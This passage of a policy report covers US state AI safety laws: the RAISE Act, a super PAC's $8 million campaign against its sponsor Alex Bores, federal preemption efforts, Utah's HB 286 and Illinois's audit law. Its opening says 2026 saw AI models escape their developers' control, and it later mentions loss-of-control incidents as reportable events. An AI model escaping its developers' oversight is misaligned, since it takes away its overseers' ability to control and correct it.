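In September, before the law took effect, Hochul said that she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act and that the state might require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a requirement would resemble the shutdown capability in SB 1047. Nine months earlier, Hochul had insisted on removing the RAISE Act's strictest provisions. Her shift is good evidence for the opponents' prediction that a mild law leads to stronger ones, though she was also responding to a year in which AI models had escaped their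 developers' control.

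## The super PAC campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor

In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, the super PAC network Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, out of Congress. It went on to spend about $8 million against him, many times what the American Innovators Network had spent on lobbying and ads against the bill. The amount shows that the donors cared a great deal, but their reasons are less clear.

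### The network and its money

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a press release in which the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to dominate AI, "and those who support that agenda". The network therefore planned from the start to campaign against people as well as policies.

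Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, led the super PAC. They said that a "vast force" wanted to slow the deployment of AI and "erect a patchwork of regulation". Their objection to slowing AI is close to the accelerationist position, while the one about a patchwork is about which level of government should regulate it.

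The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto was also a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. Leading the Future's main committee passes money to Think Big for Democratic races and to American Mission for Republican ones. A nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, can run issue ads without disclosing its donors.

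The network's support for both parties annoyed the White House. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that the hiring of a Schumer aide was "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The network's policies mostly matched those of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, but it did not begin as a Republican Party organization.

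The founders of Andreessen Horowitz pledged $50 million, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna pledged another $50 million. The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that its main committee disclosed only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some of the difference may have gone directly to the affiliates. *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (Reuters, 2026) reported that by October 2026, FEC records showed $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders and $25 million from the Brockmans. Other backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, the investor Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity.

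### Brockman's donations and OpenAI's position

The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million of the money in their own names and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had never donated to a super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and did not let any outside group speak for it.

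Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argued that this account left things out. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had advised on the network's creation. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, denied that it or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have meant Brockman's money when he named OpenAI, since Leading the Future funds his group. Outsiders cannot check, because Build American AI, a nonprofit, does not have to name its donors.

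OpenAI's employees didn't share the political preferences of its president, Greg Brockman. They gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who had worked on that state's AI law, according to a Transformer analysis that Inc. (2026) cited. The company itself came to support the RAISE Act. The campaign against Bores is therefore good evidence of what Brockman was willing to fund, but not of OpenAI's view of the law.

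Meta's case is simpler because the company launched its own committees. Besides its California super PAC, it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Meta had praised SB 53 a few months earlier, so it was willing to accept one state's law while paying to discourage others.

### Why the network chose Bores

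The network said it was targeting Bores because of the RAISE Act. Common Dreams, citing CNBC, reported that the network accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American AI industry. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science and worked in technology for nearly a decade, replied that people who feared regulation by someone who understood their business were "telling on themselves". He called his bill "light-touch".

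At that point the bill still had its release ban and heavy fines. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which supported it, listed both among the bill's main features on the day of the announcement. Someone could therefore have attacked Bores in November and consistently accepted SB 53. The attack may also have been meant to influence Hochul, who had not yet decided whether to sign the bill.

The first television ad appeared on 10 December and, Gold reported, focused heavily on criticising Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. According to Popular Information, the ad said he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats", "crush innovation" and eliminate jobs in New York. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, were backing Bores. Popular Information found this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with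 effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Bankman-Fried had supported the movement before his arrest.

### After the law was softened

Nine days later, Hochul signed the bill on condition that legislators soften it. If the network had objected mainly to the release ban and the large fines, it had got what it wanted and could have ended its campaign.

By 19 February 2026, the network had spent $1.1 million on ads and messages against Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The total eventually passed $8 million, so the network spent about $7 million at least two months after Hochul had obtained the softer terms. In April it was still promising to spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming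 early wins*.

The ads later changed subject, attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees and receiving support from rival super PACs. Palantir can't have been the donors' real objection, because one of its founders was among the network's backers. Super PACs choose messages that they think will persuade voters, and a primary voter in Manhattan was more likely to dislike Palantir than to worry about safety frameworks. The network's first ad for a candidate it supported, the Texas Republican Chris Gober, did not mention AI either. The content of the ads is therefore weak evidence of why the donors paid for them.

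Leading the Future also changed its position on the law. By early June, according to Transformer, it had endorsed the RAISE Act while still spending money to defeat the act's sponsor. Transformer noted that this matched OpenAI's shift toward supporting state laws, whereas the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had opposed the act. The endorsement may have been sincere, but it was also politically convenient in New York, where 84% of respondents to a 2025 poll supported the bill.

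### The money and the result

The campaign against Bores led groups that favored stricter rules to enter the race. The largest was Public First, a network founded by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic gave $20 million to its main organization, Public First Action, in February 2026, and had given at least $40 million by October. The table uses the totals in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed FEC records, also put Think Big's spending against Bores at more than $8 million.

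| Committee | Source of support | Spending | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Over $8 million | Against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network, indirectly funded by Anthropic | Over $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety | $2.5 million | For Bores |

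Pro-safety committees spent more than $19 million in all, well over twice what the network spent, though published figures differ a little. Bloomberg later put Public First's share at $15 million, while Leading the Future claimed on primary day that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million.

*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reported that the network also accused "Anthropic and its allies" of starting the spending war. In this race, Leading the Future spent first. It announced its campaign in November, was running ads in December, and had already spent $1.1 million when Bloomberg Government reported a $450,000 contribution from Public First's Democratic arm in February. The network has a better case about the years before the race. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress,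 said the super PAC would probably not have existed if Anthropic had not tried to advance AI laws.

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district on 23 June. With most of the votes counted, Transformer reported that Lasher had 39% to Bores's 35%. Our Town Downtown reported 39.1% to about 34%.

The ads may not have decided the race. Lasher had been the favorite throughout. His mentor Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him, and so did Hochul, for whom he had been policy director. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's estimated chance of winning rose from 10% when the network entered the race to 31% on the eve of the vote. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had supported the RAISE Act, said in Axios'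 *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that a backlash against the ads had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls. The pro-safety committees' $19 million or ordinary campaigning could equally explain the rise. The result is even weaker evidence of what voters thought of the law, because Blue Rose Research found that American voters ranked AI only 29th among 39 issues.

### Three ways to read the campaign

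The network may have been punishing Bores for a strict bill rather than a light law. Its stated reason and its first ad suggest that it targeted him over the RAISE Act, but the version it named was the June bill, which was not light, and it later endorsed the lighter amended law. Donors could consistently have accepted the amended law while still holding the June bill against Bores, since Hochul had insisted on the changes and he had not asked for them.

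Lasher's record weakens this reading. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06453*, a page on a legislative tracking site, lists him as a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, which agrees with Axios. He also supports a national moratorium on building data centers, which would probably cost AI investors far more than a duty to publish safety documents. The network did not campaign for Lasher, but its spending against Bores helped his opponents, most obviously Lasher. A network that wanted to punish supporters of the act would have had reason to attack both men.

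Leading the Future also had a better target in California, Wiener, who was running for Congress the same year. But Transformer reported in June that Bores was the only candidate the super PAC had opposed. It may have chosen Bores because he looked easier to beat.

A second interpretation is that the campaign was meant to deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, since defeating Bores could not repeal the RAISE Act. Alyssa Cass, a strategist who worked with the Bores campaign, said the network wanted to show members of Congress that regulating AI would bring "complete political destruction". Cass had an obvious interest in saying so, but Kovacevich, whose trade group had opposed the RAISE Act, gave Rogelberg much the same explanation. He said the message was a warning that politicians who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input would become targets. Bores did not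 fit that description well, because he had shown drafts of the bill to leading AI companies before introducing it.

Deterrence explains more of the evidence than punishment does. It explains why the network modeled itself on Fairshake, why it concentrated on a bill's lead sponsor and ignored a co-sponsor, and why it kept spending after the law had changed. The ads about Palantir are also consistent with deterrence, since other politicians would know why the network had paid for them even if voters did not. Vlasto's statement after the primary fits less well, because a group that wants to frighten politicians should advertise its victories, and the statement did not mention Bores. Calvin thought the network knew it had not caused the result. The network may also have decided that boasting would turn more voters against the industry.

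The remaining possibility is that the donors objected to Bores himself. His platform for Congress went beyond the RAISE Act to include independent safety tests for frontier models and plans for a possible kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and taking equity in frontier companies to pay for direct payments to Americans who lost work to AI. An investor could tolerate the amended RAISE Act and still want to keep him out of the House because of these proposals. But the tax proposal came five months after the network had targeted him, so it can explain only why the spending continued.

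In May, Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had said that AI needed regulating, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The endorsements count against the idea that it opposed everyone who wanted rules, and somewhat support its statement that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". They would also make sense if the group wanted to show politicians that they could safely talk about regulation as long as they did not lead the push for it.

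The evidence favors deterrence as the motive, though hostility to Bores's wider program probably played a growing part. Of the four explanations for opposing these laws, strategy seems to account for most of the campaign. Compliance cost explains little of it, because the RAISE Act imposes no duties on the network's largest donors, who were investors and individuals, though they own shares in companies the Act covers.

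### From the primary to the November elections

After the primary, Vlasto said that the network would support politicians who worked for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails" to protect children, users and communities. The tone had changed since November, when the network had accused Bores of trying to handcuff an industry, but the network still wanted a single national rule. In 2025 it and Build American AI had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws, and in October 2026 Reuters reported that Build American AI was still running ads asking Congress to replace state rules with a national standard. Leading the Future also still opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development".

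By endorsing the RAISE Act, the network had accepted a specific set of duties, which a general call for guardrails would not have required. But many of the candidates it backed seemed to want less. Andy Barr, its choice for the Senate in Kentucky, supported a federal law that would stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation.

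The network's finances weakened in the autumn. The Brockmans cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after strong protests from OpenAI employees, and Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at the company, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October, saying through a spokesperson that he would not give again. This left the network more dependent on Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, whose objections to state regulation had softened less than OpenAI's.

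Leading the Future spent at least $54 million during the election cycle, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. The difference in win rates means little because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis relayed by HR NEWS.

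The network's riskier spending on candidates went badly. It and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) attributes many such losses to strongly unfavorable national political conditions. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favor of state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed.

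The campaign against Bores did not deter the legislators best placed to write the next law. Wiener and Rutinel both won seats in the House with help from Public First. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's money. Leading the Future nevertheless said it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

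Hunt responded to the results by noting that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, and he called for a broad coalition to pass it. The same rule lets a minority of senators block a bill, so the network's allies in Congress could help it without passing anything. Rogelberg had judged in June that a slow Congress favored Leading the Future, but this is only partly true, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force and other states can add to them while Congress does nothing. Donors who object mainly to state laws therefore need Congress to act.

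## Federal attempts to stop state AI laws, and Utah's HB 286

In June 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill and New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, Republican senators proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without offering federal safety rules to replace them. President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order that December, and two months later his staff told Utah's legislators to drop HB 286, a Republican bill modeled on SB 53.

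These attempts reveal more about the opponents' motives than lobbying against one bill does. Someone who opposes one bill may dislike its fines, deadlines or definition of an incident, and outsiders have to guess which. A moratorium blocks mild and harsh laws alike, including ones not yet written, so complaints about wording can't justify it. A preference for federal rules can't easily justify it either when nobody is proposing any. A supporter has to believe that states should not regulate AI even when nobody else does, or that fifty different laws are worse than none.

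Someone who sincerely wants a national standard could still defend a freeze as a way to give Congress time to write one, but Congress hardly needs ten years. A freeze would also remove one reason for Congress to hurry, since companies would no longer be asking for relief from conflicting state laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to insert the moratorium into that summer's budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) attributes the proposal to a group of Republican senators, so some of its backers must have voted to remove it, presumably knowing by then that they had lost.

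The largest developers kept seeking preemption after the vote. On 21 August, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and the Republican-led Congress to stop states from regulating their AI businesses. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had asked California to accept federal and European arrangements as compliance with its own rules. Meta would praise SB 53 the following month. A company could evidently accept one state's law while trying to prevent the next, which fits McCune's complaint about precedent better than an objection to what SB 53 requires. Leading the Future also ran a $10 million campaign for preemption that year.

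The idea of a moratorium on state AI laws returned to Congress in the autumn. Trump said in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) describes unsuccessful attempts around that time to advance a moratorium backed by the White House.

CCIA had opposed both SB 53 and the June version of the RAISE Act. That November, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is mainly a forecast of economic growth, and is little evidence of what companies spend on complying with state laws.

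The patchwork was also smaller than it looks from the usual figures. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. But MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most of the year's laws dealt with specific harms and only 26 placed broad mandates on private companies.

Developers disagreed about how far federal law should override state AI laws. By June 2026, when House members were drafting a new preemption bill, Anthropic was arguing that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states.

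### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on federal money (Mondaq, *March 2026*, 2026). Trump did not claim to repeal any state law, which a president cannot do. Andy Jung of TechFreedom reviewed the agencies' progress on 22 June 2026 in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

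| Agency | Task under the order | Progress by 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws | Due 11 March, not published |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband funds to states with such laws | Due 11 March, not published |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Due 11 March, not published |
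| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws | Waiting for the Commerce evaluation |

The sequence of tasks suggests that moving the duties from the states to Washington was not the administration's main goal. The FCC's task was the only one that could have produced a federal counterpart to SB 53, and it came last. The FCC did not have to begin until 90 days after Commerce published its list, and then only had to consider a standard. However, the order also called for recommendations to Congress, which the White House published in March.

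Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in ways that may violate the First Amendment, the objection NetChoice raises against the RAISE Act. But he also told the FCC to consider its own disclosure rule, which would face the same objection.

The order put at risk about $21 billion of the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, which Congress created to extend high-speed internet. The $21 billion was not needed for building networks. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the executive branch has limited power to change the conditions on grants that Congress established. He called the whole plan "a hodgepodge of . . . faulty legal theories."

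In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) noted that the agencies had little time for difficult work, since any new policy would have to survive in court. An FTC spokesman said the agency's statement would come out "very soon", but it still had not appeared two months later.

### Whether the order reached SB 53 or the RAISE Act

Trump named only one state law in the order, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". By late June 2026 Commerce had not published an official list, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was on one. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July again singled out the Colorado law, although the state had already repealed it.

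Two Republican congressmen, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, did ask Commerce to include the RAISE Act. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 19 February, they described the act as a burden on innovation that imposed annual audits and broad liability (Evans, 2026). They cited an early print of the bill, from before lawmakers dropped the audits and Hochul negotiated her rewrite. They left out SB 53, but they were writing about their home states, so the omission does not imply approval.

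Axios reported that David Sacks had criticized SB 53 as part of a patchwork. His criticism had no legal effect. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that, as of mid-June, the White House had given no indication that it had enforced the order by suing a state or withholding money.

Contrary to that account, the Justice Department had by then joined a private lawsuit against Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to stop the state's AI Act from taking effect. About two weeks later the department intervened on xAI's side, and the same day Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement. Jung counted this as the task force's first win. It is a limited precedent, since the state had stopped defending immediate enforcement before the court acted, and legislators later replaced the law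 with a narrower one.

The suit's grounds matter more for SB 53 than the suit's outcome. The Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act imposes a comparable duty, so this argument would not work against them. xAI's own claims would apply to them more easily. These include compelled speech, vague wording and interference with interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

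The department sided with xAI again in August 2026, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a case between other parties, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). McCune and the NetChoice coalition had argued that states should act against harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, and Minnesota's law targets one harmful use. The department may have had narrow legal reasons for its filing, but a state that followed their advice could still face federal opposition in court.

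### The argument from interstate commerce

One of the task force's stated grounds for challenging state laws is that they burden interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Andreessen Horowitz had made the same argument against SB 1047, relying on the test that weighs that burden against a law's local benefits.

Evans and Langworthy instead stressed the reach of the RAISE Act. The version they quoted covered models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York state", and they said this would make New York "a de facto national regulator" because developers sell the same model everywhere. The same wording addresses one of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints about SB 1047, that it was not limited to companies doing business in California.

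The argument that a state law reaches too far beyond the state's borders has become harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The justices refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. They were more suspicious of laws that favor local companies over outsiders. If anything, SB 53 does the opposite, since several of the few companies it fully covers are headquartered in California.

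Courts can still apply the balancing test after that case, but an opponent using it against a transparency law would have to show that publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents costs far more than the information is worth. A court that took catastrophic risk seriously would be unlikely to agree, and even without that concern, the expense is modest for very large companies.

Opponents have a stronger case about the combined effect of many laws. Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company subject to both kinds of law can't comply by obeying the stricter one. The frontier AI laws don't conflict in this way,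 since a developer that meets New York's shorter deadline for incident reports also meets California's. Their argument would be stronger if states began to define incidents or set safety standards in incompatible ways.

Even a good constitutional argument would not give the president the general preemption he asked for. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with airline deregulation and federal limits on vehicle emissions, where Congress itself displaced state rules. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, told MS NOW in *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress the president had no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department can still ask a court to strike down a law that violates the Constitution, but as Jung pointed out, it has to challenge one law at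 a time, and its task is harder when no private company has sued first. Jung, whose employer TechFreedom opposed SB 1047 on principle, thought the campaign for preemption belonged in Congress.

### Whether the pressure worked

Brennen counted 109 new AI laws from 29 states in the first half of 2026, compared with 121 from 39 states a year earlier. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session on 1 July, so the gap may have narrowed later.

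If the threat to broadband money had caused the decline, states with more funding at risk should have been more cautious about passing AI laws, but the evidence for this is thin. States that had passed AI laws had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for states that had not. That order would reverse if California alone moved into the first group, as Brennen expected it to. Party control also made little difference. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

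Brennen found clearer signs that the order had affected which subjects states chose. More of the new laws concerned child safety and data centers, both of which Trump had said he would leave to the states. Public anger about chatbots and electricity bills could also explain this change. The administration also tried to influence states by calling legislators directly. Its intervention in Utah is the best-documented example.

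### What HB 286 would have required

In 2024 Utah became the first state to make companies disclose when people were interacting with generative AI, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google salesman, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. He often told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT and whose family is suing OpenAI.

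The version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) that went to the House floor followed SB 53 closely. It used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and the same 15-day deadline for incident reports. Its duties for large developers were also largely the same, though it called the safety framework a public safety plan. It also allowed for equivalent federal reporting rules.

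The main addition was a child protection plan for any large developer's chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The company would have had to explain how it assessed and reduced the risk of the chatbot doing something that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. As with catastrophic risks, the state would not have specified which safeguards were good enough.

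HB 286 was stricter than SB 53 in several less visible ways. Unauthorized access to a model's weights would have been a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, and so would a loss of control that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 covers neither case unless it leads to death or injury. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York's amended law.

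The whistleblower rules were also broader, covering all employees of a frontier developer, not just those who work on safety. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for damages, reinstatement and twice the lost pay. But the employer could have recovered its legal fees if the suit had no reasonable basis.

However, the bill required less of smaller frontier developers than SB 53 does. They would have had to avoid misleading statements about risk and follow the whistleblower rules, but would not have had to publish a transparency report or report incidents. HB 286 was still a transparency bill, and a company already complying with SB 53 could have reused most of its paperwork.

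### How the bill stopped

The House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee approved the bill on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). It reached the House floor on 5 February, where members "circled" it, or set it aside without a vote. The White House wrote its memo a week later. The bill never came back to the floor, and on 6 March the House filed it among the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

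Accounts of these events differ. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, but it never reached the Senate. The mistake may have arisen because the memo was addressed to the Senate majority leader. UPR reported that the memo came a few days before the House set the bill aside, but the action log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the memo came afterwards.

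The memo therefore cannot have caused the first delay, though the White House still may have. On 15 February Axios reported that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him not to move the bill forward. Those talks could have begun before 5 February. The memo more likely explains why the bill did not advance later, since the House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and would keep studying the bill.

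### What the White House objected to

In a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda." The memo gave no reasons, cited no law and requested no changes. According to a source quoted by Axios, a White House official said privately that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him. The California trade associations, by contrast, had sent Wiener pages of amendments.

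Utah's Republican leaders offered national security as an explanation on the administration's behalf. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security, but did not explain how when asked. In *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, Cabrera (2026) quoted Schultz as saying he could understand concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill's text does not support that description. HB 286 put duties on private companies, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let developers redact anything that would endanger national security. A legislator worried about leaks could have asked for tighter rules on who could see the confidential reports.

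The child protection plan was probably not the main problem either. Trump had exempted child safety laws from the preemption he wanted, and Sacks had said, "We're not pushing back on that." The White House could have asked Fiefia to remove the plan. Fiefia also had a second bill, on companion chatbots, which would have set rules for how companies' products must behave. It required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person, and banned content that promoted suicide. The House passed it with 68 votes in favor on 20 February, eight days after the memo, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). That was Utah's decision, not the White House's, but it suggests that legislators did not think the administration objected to child safety rules in general.

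Concern about the bill's cost to companies is a poor explanation for the memo. The bill exempted nearly all startups, and the few companies it fully covered already had most of the same duties in California. Any added cost came from particular provisions, such as the broader definition of an incident, and an official worried about those could have tried to negotiate changes to them.

An objection to states regulating frontier developers fits much better, because no amendment could have turned Fiefia's bill into a federal one. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a critical newsletter article, argued that the opposition was inconsistent even on those terms. Sacks had praised Hochul for bringing the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, and Fiefia had copied SB 53 from the start. A reasonable answer is that Hochul was reducing the differences between two laws, one of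 which had already passed her legislature, while Fiefia was adding a third. But that answer works only for someone who wants fewer state laws, however similar they are.

The memo would read the same if the White House objected on principle to anyone imposing these duties, including Congress. The White House may also have had strategic reasons. A Republican state's version of SB 53 would have made such laws harder to dismiss as a Democratic project. Axios also noted that, as Congress prepared for another fight over preemption, matching state laws could become a national standard in practice.

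### Republicans who disagreed

A group of Republican state lawmakers protested in a joint letter that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' attempts to make legislators in Utah and elsewhere abandon AI safety bills, according to Mintz (2026). Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said that regulation should be left to the states, but his examples were narrower. "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he said, but selling sexualized chatbots to children in Utah was another matter. These examples support the child protection plan much better than the rules on catastrophic risk.

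After Trump signed the order, Fiefia said that he supported a national framework but that it should come through Congress, and that states should be free to protect people until then. In June he and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a proposal by House members to freeze some state AI laws for three years.

On 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he won the seat in November. The White House's opposition did not end his career in a Republican district, but the result is weak evidence that voters supported HB 286, since they had many other reasons to choose between the two men.

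At the December panel, Fiefia said that he would bring the bill back in the next session. He thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, the federal government would eventually take over the half of HB 286 that came from SB 53. But he doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and he did not want to wait. Utah's legislators were also considering making independent audits mandatory, so the next version may be stricter than the one the White House refused to amend.

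## The audit laws of 2026 in Illinois and California

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act showed how opponents reacted when legislators made a bill lighter. The outside audit laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 show how they reacted to heavier requirements. An opponent who resisted disclosure because of its cost should resist audits more strongly, since paying an outsider to inspect a company's safety work costs more than publishing a description of it. Several trade associations did roughly that, while OpenAI did the opposite.

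### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state to regulate large frontier developers and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in 2025.

Most of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the earlier California and New York laws. The version that the state Senate passed in May has California's computing threshold, revenue threshold and narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Its 72-hour reporting deadline, registration duty and fees resemble New York's.

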